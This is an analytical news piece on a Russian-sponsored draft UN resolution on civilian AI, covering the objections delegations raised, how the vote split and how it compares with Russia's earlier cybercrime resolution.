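The Russian draft resolution would have the General Assembly endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can serve development, and support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also covers technology transfer, linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. One of the draft's 13 points concerns respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. None of the reported provisions would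 start treaty negotiations or require a company to test a model.

The objections were about both content and procedure. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This may refer to open-source AI, since Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said other delegations had complained that it received too much attention. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

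Chumakov gave a different explanation. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology and helping poorer countries. He may be partly right, as rich countries have long resisted UN language on technology transfer. But this can't be the full explanation, because Zambia abstained for nearly the opposite reason. Its delegate pointed out that nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue.

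Mills calls the result the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded, which is a fair description given the vote counts. In February, only two countries had voted against the Panel's members. The Committee voted on 12 of its 13 texts on the day of the result, so a recorded vote was not unusual, but a draft on international trade drew only three votes against.

The vote is a very poor measure of support for binding rules, though. Norway, which had launched the Call for Control with Finland, voted against the draft, as did Canada and Australia, which had signed the Call. All three want international oversight of frontier models, while some of the governments that voted in favour mainly wanted technology and training. Mexico voted yes but asked other governments to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

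The draft probably also lost some votes because Russia sponsored it. Many Western governments distrust Russian proposals on digital policy after years of argument over the cybercrime convention. A similar draft from Singapore, with co-sponsors from several regions, might have passed without a vote. The news reports list only some of the countries on each side and do not include Singapore's vote.

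The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December. The Assembly usually takes up the Second Committee's texts in the middle or second half of the month, and it seldom reverses the Committee because the same 193 states vote in both. The 79 votes in favour were 58% of those cast for or against, enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the two-thirds the Assembly requires on questions it classes as important.

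Russia's cybercrime proposal also received 79 votes in favour, in December 2019, and the talks that followed ended in a treaty. A state that wanted an AI convention could therefore try to open negotiations despite strong objections. However, the cybercrime resolution set up a committee to write a convention, and as of 5 December 2026, no state, including Singapore, was known to have tabled a resolution to do the same for AI.
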